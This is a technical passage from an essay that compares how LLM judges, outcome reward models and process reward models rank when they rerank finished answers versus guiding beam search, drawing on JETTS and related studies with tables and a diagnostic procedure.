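For example, Llama-3.1-8B solved 85.67% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K with its most likely response. A perfect choice among its ten responses would have solved 96.44%, a gain of 10.77 points. SFR-Judge 70B's choices solved 93.71%, a gain of 8.04 points, so the judge's score is 8.04 / 10.77 = 0.747.

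Dividing by the available improvement puts easy and hard datasets on one scale, but magnifies small differences where there is little to gain. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 142 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval+ by itself, and perfect selection would have raised that to 154, so each problem changes the score by 1/12. Prometheus-2 7B selected correct programs for only 123 problems and scored about −1.58.

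The value of p_best also depends on the role. With Llama-3.1-70B on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, it was 62.6% for reranking and 67.1% for beam search. A judge's two scores are therefore on different scales, so comparisons between roles should use ranks.

| Judge | Reranking, all tasks | Reranking, math and code | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.172 | 0.132 |
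| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.148 | 0.138 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.046 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | −0.029 | 0.047 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 | −0.034 | 0.015 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | −0.190 | −0.083 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.232 | −0.100 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.174 | −0.021 |

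The first and last columns of scores come from the published leaderboard. The Spearman rank correlation between them is 0.89 (1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones), and the two columns rank six of the 45 pairs of judges in opposite orders.

Those two columns also differ in tasks and protocol. The leaderboard's reranking score includes the instruction-following tasks and uses each judge's best protocol. For both Prometheus models, that was rating responses one at a time, although they compared pairs in the beam searches. The middle column removes these differences by averaging the published reranking results over only the 36 combinations of dataset and generator in math and programming. It uses pairwise comparison for every judge except Themis, which can only give ratings. The correlation with beam search then rises to 0.93, and only four pairs of judges change places.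 Themis no longer swaps places with either Prometheus model, so those two apparent reversals came from the protocol and the choice of tasks.

Most of the agreement comes from large differences in quality. The three 70B judges rank in the top three in both roles, and Themis and the Prometheus models rank in the bottom three. For the four judges in the middle, the rank correlation between the roles is exactly 0. A reranking test on JETTS can therefore justify choosing a 70B judge over an 8B one, but it is little help in choosing among judges of similar quality.

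Under the narrower average, SFR-Judge 8B still leads SFR-Judge 12B by 0.036 in reranking and trails it by 0.046 in beam search. But the reranking lead could be noise. Its standard error across the 36 combinations is 0.020, which gives a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.075. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the combinations share problems and generators. About three fifths of the lead also comes from one set of programming problems, MBPP+. Under the test procedure above, the reranking comparison is undecided, so this pair doesn't count as an established reversal.

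### Is reranking a good proxy?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reranking and beam search draw on the same underlying judging ability, so they recommend reranking as a low-compute proxy. One of their reasons is that a judge's size has similar effects in both roles. On math, a judge helps more the larger it is relative to the generator, and judges about a tenth of the generator's size tend to do harm. On programming problems, relative size makes no significant difference in either role.

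The paper also includes scatter plots in which reranking and beam search results are strongly correlated. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each point is one combination of dataset and generator. Any judge can improve results more easily on some combinations than on others, which would produce a correlation even if the judges' ranking changed completely. The correlation across judges avoids this problem, but it is based on only ten judges.

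Reranking is at least a better proxy for beam search performance than accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark in which judges choose between two fixed responses. Skywork-Critic 8B is only about 4% less accurate than the 70B version on RewardBench. On JETTS, the 8B model scores 0.039 in reranking and 0.046 in beam search, while the 70B model scores 0.177 and 0.132. RewardBench pairs responses from different generators, so a judge can often pick the better one by its style. In both JETTS roles, the judge compares responses from one generator, which look more alike.

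To test whether beam search is hard for judges because the text is unfinished, JETTS used lookahead, which completes each prefix before it is judged. On math, lookahead helped seven of the ten judges, a few of them by a factor of two or three, and slightly hurt the other three. On programming problems, five judges improved and five got worse, mostly by small amounts. If unfinished text were the main obstacle, lookahead should have helped nearly all of the judges.

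Judges that reranked well tended to benefit from lookahead, while weak ones tended to do better without it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak judges find short pieces of text easier to evaluate, even though they were trained only on complete responses. Lookahead therefore seems to let a judge use its offline reranking ability during the search, which helps only if the judge reranks well. Lookahead also requires the generator to write a full completion for every candidate.

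### A process reward model against the judges

The most successful verifier in the JETTS beam searches was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model. It scored 0.195, while the best judge, with ten times as many parameters, scored 0.138. The process reward model also needs only one score per candidate, so a round takes ten scores instead of 90 comparisons. Its lead was clearest on math, which it was trained on, but it also helped on programming problems, where most judges made results worse.

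We can't tell from JETTS whether this is a rank reversal, because Zhou and colleagues tested the process reward model only in beam search and outcome reward models only in reranking. The best outcome reward model scored 0.113 in reranking, below the two best judges.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Qwen process reward models, provide part of the missing comparison. They used the 7B model and two general-purpose language models for best-of-8 selection on seven problem sets. The language models judged the responses in a knockout tournament, which needs only seven pairwise comparisons per problem.

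| Verifier | Generator: Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Generator: Qwen2.5-Math-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 69.9% |
| QwQ-32B as judge | 67.6% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 66.6% | 67.7% |

A good judge can match this process reward model offline, but the same model beat every judge in JETTS online. We would expect this if guiding generation hurts judges more than process reward models. However, none of the JETTS judges took part in the best-of-8 test, and JETTS did not include the process reward model in reranking, where it might also have come first.

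The evidence suggests that rankings among judges mostly stay the same in both roles, at least between strong and weak ones, but that rankings between judges and process reward models probably change. This fits the advice of Zhou and colleagues, which makes an exception for judges that work step by step. They released the finished responses, so somebody could fill the gap in the evidence just by scoring ten of them per problem with the process reward model.

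### One process reward model in several searches

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) studied the same 7B process reward model in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They kept the generator (Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct) and the verifier fixed and varied only how the verifier was used. They tested the methods on 23 sets of math problems, and the p-values in the table compare each method with the best one across those sets.

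| Use of the verifier | Mean accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last step score | 72.7% | – |
| Best-of-8, product of step scores | 72.0% | 0.408 |
| Best-of-8, sum of step scores | 67.6% | <0.001 |
| Beam search, two versions | 71.8%, 71.9% | 0.126, 0.189 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.043 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 0.039 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 0.987 |
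| Best-first search | 46.0% | <0.001 |
| No verifier: majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 0.010 |

Coverage with eight solutions was 79.8%, which is the accuracy a perfect choice would have reached. The best method scored about 7 points below that and only 1.3 points above the majority vote.

Beam search came within a point of best-of-8, and the difference isn't significant. But it kept four prefixes and extended each six times, so it had 24 candidates per round and would usually be compared with best-of-24. Cinquin and colleagues report that the tree searches generated considerably more text than best-of-8, although the solutions they returned were shorter. With equal compute, offline selection would probably have had a larger lead.

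Greedy search, which keeps a single prefix (b = 1), did significantly worse than best-of-8. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 didn't help. Cinquin and colleagues also devised a method that keeps sampling candidates for a step until the expected rise in the best score is too small to justify another sample. This didn't help either, and its two versions reached 70.5% and 71.4%. With this verifier, searching more thoroughly for the highest score didn't produce more correct answers, although it should help when a higher score for a prefix reliably means a better chance of success.

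Monte Carlo tree search differs in that the process reward model scores only finished solutions. The search picks a promising prefix, has the generator complete it, scores the result and credits that score to every prefix along the way. Its average rank of 3.26 was the best of all the tree searches, compared with 3.13 for best-of-8. Its mean accuracy was 1.5 points lower than that of best-of-8, which suggests that it did about as well on most of the problem sets and much worse on a few.

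Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring prefix found so far, regardless of length, and stops when it reaches a finished solution. It did worst by more than 20 points, and a version adjusted for prefix length still reached only 48.1%. A likely reason is that it relies on the verifier to compare prefixes of different lengths, while beam search compares only prefixes with the same number of steps. It also lacks beam search's final selection among finished solutions, which can make up for some poor guidance.

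With one generator and one verifier, online accuracy ranged from 46.0% to 71.9%, depending on the search. Differences between verifiers are usually much smaller. An online ranking of verifiers therefore applies to a particular search, and a verifier that does well in beam search may fail in best-first search. Offline selection has a similar but smaller problem, since the rule for combining step scores changed the result by up to 5 points. If the study had used the sum of the scores, beam search would have appeared to beat best-of-8 by 4 points.

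To find out why search didn't help, Cinquin and colleagues measured how well a prefix's score correlates with the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the outcome is still open early in a solution. But search has to use the verifier's least informative scores, while best-of-8 can use the final one.

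The correlation was also higher on GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the verifier's training data, than on the other problem sets, except very far from the end. An offline test on MATH could therefore make a verifier look like a better guide than it would be on unfamiliar problems.

These results complicate the same model's success in JETTS, where it guided beam search better than ten judges did. Even the best available guide may still not be worth the compute it uses. Cinquin and colleagues studied only one pair of models and expect similar results only for verifiers with the same weaknesses.

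### Process reward models compared with one another

Zhang and colleagues report results for three process reward models in both best-of-8 selection and guided search. In the search, the generator proposed eight candidates per step and the verifier kept one. The two tests used different generators, so only the verifiers' rankings can be compared. Best-of-8 used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the search used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose outputs are more varied.

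| Verifier | Best-of-8 | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| No verifier: majority vote of 8 | 66.2% | 62.5% |

The verifiers rank in the same order in both columns. The 72B model also beats the two smaller ones on nearly every problem set in both roles, so its rank above them seems reliable.

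The two 7B models are much closer than the averages suggest. Of the 1.4 points by which the Qwen model leads in greedy search (before rounding), almost all come from one set, the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, where it scores 69.6% and Skywork 60.1%. On the other six sets the two models are practically tied online, although the Qwen model leads by about 2 points offline. On three of the seven sets they change places:

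| Problem set | Best-of-8: Skywork, Qwen | Greedy search: Skywork, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3, 97.1 | 95.3, 95.5 |
| MATH | 87.3, 88.0 | 83.2, 82.6 |
| Minerva Math | 38.2, 42.6 | 33.8, 32.0 |

Most of these gaps are under a point and could easily be noise. The change on Minerva Math is larger, but either the verifier's role or the new generator could have caused it. A change of order between two studies is weak evidence about roles, because the generator and the problems can reorder these two verifiers even when their role stays the same. In Song and colleagues' best-of-8 test, which used QwQ as the generator and a different selection of problems, Skywork beat the Qwen model by 1.7 points.

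The search results also include one comparison between an offline and an online method with the same generator. Greedy search guided by the 72B process reward model solved 66.6%, and best-of-8 with a 72B outcome reward model solved 66.5%. Zhang and colleagues note that both methods generate a similar number of tokens. They give no best-of-8 result for the process reward model with this generator, so it's unclear whether that model works better for guiding the search or for ranking finished responses.

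### How best-of-N tests can flatter a verifier

An offline test counts only final answers, even when the verifier is a process reward model, which is supposed to check the reasoning. Suppose a generator writes two solutions to 2x + 4 = 10. One adds the 2 and the 4, halves the sum and gets the right answer, 3, by luck. The other subtracts 4 to get 2x = 6, but then mistakenly writes x = 2. A strict process reward model finds an error in both and might select either. A verifier that only substitutes the final answer into the equation always selects the lucky solution, and best-of-N counts this as a success.

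After one step, the ranking of the two verifiers reverses. The strict verifier can correctly accept subtracting 4 from both sides and reject adding the 2 and the 4. The other verifier has no final answer to check, so its score is a guess.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this effect in real models. They checked a sample of solutions by hand and found that a substantial share of those with correct answers contained reasoning errors. This share grew as the problems got harder. They then tested whether process reward models could find these errors. Skywork-PRM-7B found 27.8%, Math-Shepherd 13.9%, and their own 7B model 53.9%.

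Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step of each solution received the lowest score. This step has the most influence on selection under the usual rules for combining step scores, the minimum or the product. For Skywork, Math-Shepherd and two other models, the lowest-scoring step was the final one in more than 40% of solutions, so these process reward models behave partly like outcome reward models. They think this happens because developers tune process reward models to do well in best-of-N tests.

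A third experiment varied only the source of the training labels. In *ProcessBench*, the second test in the table, a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none.

| Training labels | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Counted completions | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgments | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human judgments | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two rankings are exact opposites, but the best-of-8 scores are within one point of each other, so this test barely distinguishes between the three verifiers. All three scores are also below the majority vote of 66.2. The human-labelled set was less than a third of the size of the others and contained only MATH problems. The large differences on ProcessBench are solid evidence that the labels matter for finding errors.

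Skywork-PRM-7B relies heavily on the final step and misses most reasoning errors behind correct answers, yet its gap to the Qwen 7B model was smaller in greedy search than in best-of-8. If offline tests overrate verifiers that rely on the final answer, the gap should have been larger in greedy search. This is the only available check, and one pair of verifiers is very little evidence. The two tests also used different generators, which may have hidden the effect. Overrating explains why offline scores and error-finding scores disagree, but whether it also predicts which verifiers fall behind when they guide a search is an open question.

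### Verifiers that write out their checks

*Process Reward Models That Think* introduces ThinkPRM, a process reward model that checks every step in writing before it gives a score. The paper compares it with a process reward model that outputs only scores and with an untrained judge, all built from the same base model. ThinkPRM matched or outperformed both in best-of-N selection and outperformed both in beam search.

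These results come from different verifiers, however. The main best-of-N experiments used verifiers with 14 billion parameters, while the beam searches used ones with 1.5 billion because search is slow. The MATH-500 experiments also used different generators, Qwen-2.5-14B for best-of-N and Llama-3.2-3B for beam search. The paper includes best-of-N results for the 1.5B ThinkPRM, but only to compare two versions trained on different amounts of data. The best-of-N and beam search results together show that the training method works in both roles, but not whether any particular verifier would keep its rank.

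The beam searches isolate guidance better than most experiments do. They returned the most common answer among the surviving solutions, so the verifier did not directly choose the final answer. The 1.5B ThinkPRM beat the number-only model by about 5 points, but the test had only 100 problems, so the lead is about five problems. If 10 problems were solved with one verifier but not the other, the standard error of the difference would be 3.1 points.

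Two older verifiers, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B and Math-Shepherd, appear in both this paper and the tests of Zhang and colleagues. In best-of-8 selection, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B beat Math-Shepherd by 0.7 points with one generator and by 1.2 with another. It also did better in the beam searches on MATH-500. Both verifiers learned from counted completions, so this is another case of two verifiers of the same kind keeping their order.

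## What a score means on an unfinished solution

For online selection, a verifier should give its highest score to the prefix most likely to lead to a correct answer. Most verifiers were trained for a different task. They can still score any prefix, because a language model can process text of any length, and the search uses that score regardless of what it measures. Different kinds of verifiers can therefore perform similarly in best-of-N but differ widely in beam search.

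### Outcome reward models

Many outcome reward models learn from pairs of finished responses, with a label for the better one. The usual training method minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, named after two statisticians:

```
loss = −log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) )        σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Here r is the score of a finished response, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first response is better. A model of this kind produces an output after every token, but the loss uses only the last output.

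*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained this way may assign any value to a prefix. The proof treats the score of a response as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Training determines the sum but not how it divides among the tokens, because there are more unknowns than equations.

The shoe-shop problem shows how badly this can go. Suppose that a reward model gives these scores to four solutions:

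| First step | Final answer | Score after first step | Score when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shoes cost 3 × $40 = $120 | $144 (correct) | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| With the coupon, a pair of shoes costs $36 | $144 (correct) | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| The coupon covers only the shoes | $148 (wrong) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The coupon takes $10 off the bill | $150 (wrong) | 1.5 | −1.0 |

Both correct solutions finish with higher scores than both wrong ones, so offline selection picks a correct solution. After the first step the order is exactly reversed, and a beam search that keeps two prefixes would discard both correct solutions. The training loss would be the same with any other numbers in the third column. In an extreme case that Rashid and colleagues describe, every prefix scores zero and the whole score is assigned at the last token. Guidance then has no effect until that token.

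The theorem describes what training permits, and real models may do better because a network uses the same weights at every position and a prefix that ends with a complete sentence looks much like a short finished response. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) reports that ordinary reward models stay accurate on prefixes that end with a complete unit of meaning. Reasoning steps usually end at such points, so choosing among steps may be safer than choosing among single tokens, the case Rashid and colleagues studied. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to predict the final label after every token, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

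In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) measured the problem on pairs of chat responses. He trained standard reward models of several sizes and counted how often they preferred the better response, first with the full texts and then with only the first half of each. He also trained a second version of each model to predict its own final score at every token.

| Base model | Standard, full responses | Standard, first halves | Second version, first halves |
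|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

The smaller standard models did about as well as chance on first halves. The last column shows that the first half usually contains enough information to identify the better response, so the standard models did badly because of their training. Math solutions may differ, since a mistake near the end can spoil a solution that began well.

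### Training on prefixes

As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues propose cutting the winning and losing responses at the same length and training the reward model to prefer the winner's prefix. They prove that, with unlimited data, the score difference between two prefixes then reflects how often responses that begin with the first prefix beat responses that begin with the second.

They tested this by choosing each token using both the generator's probabilities and the reward model's score. On summaries of forum posts, training on prefixes raised the average reward from 1.57 to 2.06 when both methods always took the top-scoring token. With sampling, the new method reached 2.36, compared with 2.2 for best-of-10. On dialogue, the gain from −0.97 to −0.88 was too small to distinguish from noise, and best-of-10 scored much higher, at 0.17.

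Rashid, Wu and colleagues proved in a second paper, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), that their own remedy can misrank prefixes. Suppose that prefix P begins the best response and two poor ones, while prefix Q begins a middling response. In the three training comparisons, the best response beats the middling one, and the middling one beats each of the poor ones. P has won once and lost twice, so the model scores Q higher, although only P can lead to the best response. Q may still be the better choice if the generator usually continues P badly. But the model's scores reflect how often good and poor continuations appear in the training data, and the generator may produce them at different rates.

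In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) retrained verifiers on prefixes cut at random points, dropping the pairs on which a reference reward model disagreed with the label. They tested the original and retrained verifiers in guided search and in best-of-N. The table gives their results for a 3-billion-parameter generator. The guided-search results are from the most successful of four searches.

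| Use | Average reward: original, retrained | GPT-4 win-or-tie rate: original, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Guided search | 3.09, 3.19 | 68.0%, 74.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 3.03, 2.89 | 69.0%, 67.0% |
| Best-of-64 | 3.26, 3.04 | 71.7%, 77.7% |

The retrained verifier had a higher average reward in all four guided searches but a lower one in best-of-N. The ranking also reversed with an 8-billion-parameter generator. GPT-4's ratings mostly don't confirm this reversal, because they put the retrained verifier ahead in three of the four best-of-N comparisons. The average reward also comes from a reward model, so it may favour a verifier that scores finished text in a similar way.

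A verifier can learn to score prefixes without losing much accuracy offline. Nikulkov kept the Bradley-Terry loss and added two penalties, one for the gap between each intermediate score and the final score, and one for jumps between neighbouring scores. These penalties in effect turn an outcome reward model into a value model. Accuracy on full responses stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard models.

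Xie and colleagues also define an ideal for prefix scores. If one finished response outscores another, each of its prefixes should score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. A reward model with this property would guide a search to the response it scores highest. On pairs of dialogue responses, existing outcome reward models put the prefixes in the required order 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. No model can reach 100% in general. If the best and worst responses share an opening and a response ranked between them has a different one, the rule requires the two openings to have equal scores.

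### Correct steps and promising steps

Process reward models are trained on step-level labels, so their training covers unfinished solutions. But a score for the correctness of the steps so far is not a prediction of whether the finished solution will be correct. In one example problem, a polynomial p(x) of degree 4 has leading coefficient 1, three of its roots are 1, 2 and 3, and the task is to find p(0) + p(4). If r is the fourth root, then p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − r). This gives p(0) = 6r and p(4) = 24 − 6r, so the answer is 24 for every r.

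A solution might begin with "p(1) = p(2) = p(3) = 0", which is correct but useless because it only restates the problem. A strict process reward model should score this step as highly as the step that factors p(x), so its scores would not favor the factoring step during the search.

Another solution factors p(x) but contains a sign error, p(0) = −6r. The process reward model should give this step a low score. The sum is then 24 − 12r, which depends on r even though the problem has a single answer. A generator that detects this conflict can go back and correct the sign, so this prefix might lead to a correct answer more often than the one that restated the problem.

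A flawed step can even reliably lead to the right answer. The problem does not specify that the fourth root is 4, but a solution that assumes it gets p(0) = 24 and p(4) = 0, which give the correct sum. A value model should score this prefix close to 1, and a process reward model should score it close to 0. The value model is the better guide if only the answer matters, and the process reward model is better if the proof must be valid.

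Correctness is least informative when the generator is good, because most candidate steps are then correct and receive similar scores. Labels can partly account for usefulness. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, had a language model label steps as correct, incorrect or unnecessary, and told it to use "correct" only for steps that also help solve the problem. These labels identify steps that contribute nothing, but they don't show which of two useful steps is more likely to lead to a correct answer.

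### The value of a prefix depends on who finishes it

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) interprets a process reward as the chance that a prefix will end in a correct answer. That chance depends on the generator that writes the rest. For example, two generators might continue the polynomial problem. Generator X checks its work but makes mistakes in long algebra, while Generator Y is good at algebra but never checks its work.

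| Prefix | Success with X | Success with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the sign error p(0) = −6r | 60% | 10% |
| Correct, but writes p(x) as x⁴ + ax³ + bx² + cx + d | 40% | 80% |

The first prefix is better for X and the second is better for Y. A value model trained on completions from X would steer Y to the wrong prefix, even if it had learned X's success rates perfectly. Offline selection avoids this problem because a finished solution is right or wrong regardless of which model generated it. Solutions in an unfamiliar generator's style may still be harder for a verifier to judge.

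Rashid and colleagues (2025) treat the score's dependence on the generator as a defect. In their example, opening P leads with equal probability to a response worth 6 or one worth −6, while opening Q always leads to a response worth 4. The expected values are 0 and 4, so a value model ranks Q higher, although only P can lead to the best response. They propose scoring a prefix by its best continuation instead.

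Which opening is better depends on how many continuations follow it. If the generator writes one continuation, Q is better. If it writes three continuations of P and a perfect verifier picks one, the result is 6 with probability 7/8 and −6 otherwise, an average of 4.5, so P is better. With two continuations the average is only 3. The correct value of a prefix therefore depends on both the generator and the amount of search that follows, but most training labels assume a single unguided continuation.

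A change of generator may do less damage than the polynomial example suggests. Nikulkov found that his models' accuracy on partial responses was no more sensitive to such a change than their accuracy on full ones. He tested chat responses, so the result may not hold for math solutions.

The labels are also noisy. With eight completions per step, a common choice, the estimated success rate has a standard error of up to 0.18, so a prefix with a true success rate of 50% will often get a label of 3/8 or 5/8. Averaging over many training examples reduces this noise, but few share exactly the same prefix.

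### Combining correctness and value

Chen, He and colleagues used a test by Song and colleagues to compare how accurately the two kinds of score detect faulty steps at different positions in a solution. Their process reward model was more accurate at early steps, and their value model was more accurate at later ones.

The value model's weakness on early steps may come partly from the test. If the generator usually repairs an early mistake, the prefix should get a fairly high value, but a test of error detection counts that high score as a failure. Early outcomes are also harder to predict because more of the solution is still unwritten.

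BiRM, the verifier that the paper introduces, produces both scores. Two small output layers share one language model. One layer learned from correctness labels, and the other learned from the share of eight completions that reached the right answer. The combined score follows the pattern of A*, a classic algorithm for finding shortest paths, which adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost that remains:

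```
f(prefix) = g(prefix) + β · h(prefix)

g   correctness of the steps so far, combined into one number
h   estimated chance of reaching a correct answer
β   weight of the estimate
```

The analogy with A* is loose because in A* g and h measure separate parts of a path, whereas a solution's chance of success already reflects any mistakes in the steps so far. If h gave that chance exactly, adding g could only make the forecast worse. Adding g can help because h is an imperfect estimate, especially early on, when g is more reliable.

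BiRM did better than a process reward model and an outcome model in most tests. With a Llama generator and 100 candidates per round, beam search on MATH-500 solved 46.1% of problems with BiRM, 42.3% with the process reward model and 41.1% with the outcome model. However, the weight β needed tuning and ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 across generators and problem sets, so a user with a new task would have to find a suitable value.

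The same experiments contain one of the clearest signs of a rank reversal between verifiers. These are the results on GSM8K with the generator built on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Verifier | Best-of-128 | Best-of-512 | Beam search, K = 20 | Beam search, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 92.0% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| Process reward model | 92.7% | 92.9% | 89.2% | 88.4% |
| BiRM | 93.1% | 93.2% | 90.6% | 91.7% |

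The process reward model beat the outcome model offline but lost to it online. The online result is consistent with the theorem because Chen and colleagues trained their outcome model to predict the final label at every token. That made it close to a value model, which forecasts success, so one would expect it to guide the search well.

Both roles used the same generator and problems, unlike most of the comparisons in the previous section. The online lead at K = 100 also holds at each of the three beam widths tested. The offline lead is less secure. It is 0.7 points with 128 candidates and reaches 1.6 points only with 512, a larger budget than any of the beam searches had. On MATH-500 with the same generator, the process reward model led in beam search at both budgets, while offline it led by 0.7 points with 128 candidates and trailed by 1.0 with 512. So the reversal is likely on grade-school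 problems, but it may not extend to harder ones.

### Judges

A judge can be prompted to assess a prefix, but its training data usually consists of verdicts on finished responses. Rashid and colleagues point out that people find partial responses hard to compare, and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons. Training on these datasets gives a judge few examples of good beginnings.

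Several ways of judging finished solutions also don't work well on prefixes. A judge can solve a math problem itself and check whether the candidate's answer matches, but a prefix has no answer to check. Criteria such as completeness penalise every prefix or reward the one that has got further. A capable judge could try to finish each solution itself, but whether it succeeds may be a poor guide to whether a weaker generator can.

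Direct measurements on math prefixes are scarce, but Xie and colleagues provide some evidence from dialogue. They used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 as stand-ins for human preferences and compared the models' preferences between prefixes with the order of the finished responses. The two agreed less than 45% of the time for 5-token prefixes and less than 65% for 50-token prefixes. The second figure is more informative because five tokens are too few to judge. It suggests that general-purpose judges get some signal from a prefix, but far too little to guide a search reliably.

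### Perplexity as a score

The generator's own probabilities provide a score without extra training. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to each successive token. Choosing the prefix with the lowest perplexity therefore favors predictable text, so it can select a fluent mistake over an unusual but essential step.

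Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, compared perplexity with Math-Shepherd as a guide for beam search. They used three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. A beam of width k kept k prefixes and extended each one k times, so width 4 produced 16 candidates per step and width 1 involved no selection. They ran each setting three times at a temperature of 0.7.

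| Generator | Perplexity: width 1 | Perplexity: width 4 | Math-Shepherd: width 1 | Math-Shepherd: width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

With perplexity as the score, widening the search did not improve accuracy for any generator, although it took many times more computation. Accuracy fell with Llama and Mistral, but by less than two standard errors if the two widths are treated as independent. There is stronger evidence that Math-Shepherd is the better score, since at width 4 it beat perplexity by 11.1 points with Llama and 12.7 with Mistral, both more than 2.5 standard errors.

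When Dalal and colleagues looked more closely at Mistral on the biology questions, they found that the two best candidates differed by less than 0.1 in score in 44.3% of 2,770 selections. They interpret these selections as nearly random. One cause may be that they calculated perplexity over the question and all the steps so far. If a new step makes up 40 of 400 tokens, nine tenths of the average comes from text shared by candidates with the same parent. Scoring only the new step would separate the candidates more, though the score would still measure predictability.

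A narrow gap between the first and second candidates matters less than it sounds, because a beam of width 4 keeps both. The gap between the fourth and fifth candidates determines which prefixes survive. Dalal and colleagues found that perplexity guides these searches poorly, but they didn't use it for best-of-N, so their study doesn't show whether it would do better offline.

### Lookahead

Lookahead completes each prefix before the verifier scores it, so an outcome reward model or a judge can score the kind of text it was built for. In a test by Rashid and colleagues, a reward model agreed with human choices between summaries 80% of the time when the summaries were complete, but only 43% to 50% of the time when they were cut at a quarter, half or three quarters of their length. The test used only about ten pairs of summaries at each length, but the result fits Nikulkov's much larger gap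 between full responses and first halves.

Lookahead would help verifier A in the sixteen-step example, where it judged finished solutions perfectly but scored prefixes at random. If lookahead completes all four candidates after the first step, A finds a correct solution 66.7% of the time, compared with 34.0% for its whole search without lookahead. But those four solutions use up the sixteen-step budget, so the first round of lookahead is the same as best-of-4.

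Later rounds are useful if the completed solutions show which prefixes are promising, but a single completion is weak evidence. Suppose one prefix succeeds 70% of the time and another 40%, and the verifier is perfect on finished solutions. With one completion of each, the better prefix scores higher 42% of the time, the worse one scores higher 12% of the time, and they tie otherwise. If the search breaks ties at random, it picks the better prefix 65% of the time. With eight completions of each, this rises to 89%.

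For solutions of L steps, completing every candidate once multiplies the number of generated steps by (L + 1)/2. A twelve-step search with 16 candidates per round normally generates 192 steps. With one completion per candidate, it generates 1,248 steps, enough for 104 full solutions, so the fair offline comparison is best-of-104. With eight completions per candidate, it generates 8,640 steps, enough for 720 full solutions.

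A program can save some of this computation by keeping the completed solutions as candidates for the final answer, or by looking only a few steps ahead. With a short lookahead, though, the verifier again has to score unfinished text. Lookahead also can't fix a verifier that ranks finished solutions badly, as the JETTS results suggested.

### Measuring agreement at each depth

One can test directly what a verifier's scores mean on prefixes by completing each prefix in a sample many times and comparing its score with its success rate. *PS-PPO* (2026) used such completions for a related purpose, cutting one solution to each MATH-500 problem at 50% and 75% of its length and having the generator complete each prefix 32 times. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 73.4% of the halfway prefixes succeeded at least 80% of the time. Among solutions that ended correctly, 16.9% were below that success rate halfway through,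 and 7.1% at three quarters.

Many outcomes are therefore fairly settled by the middle of a solution. This includes easy problems on which almost any prefix succeeds, though, and these say little about a verifier's ability to choose. A test for online selection needs several prefixes per problem, with different chances of success:

```
depth diagnostic (generator, verifiers, problems):
    write 8 solutions to each problem
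    cut each solution after 2, 4 and 8 steps
    for every prefix:
        complete it 32 times with the same generator
        success rate = share of completions with a correct answer
        score the prefix once with every verifier
    for every depth and verifier:
        compare pairs of prefixes that belong to the same problem
        agreement = share of pairs in which the prefix with the
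                    higher success rate also has the higher score
    plot agreement against depth, with finished solutions last
```

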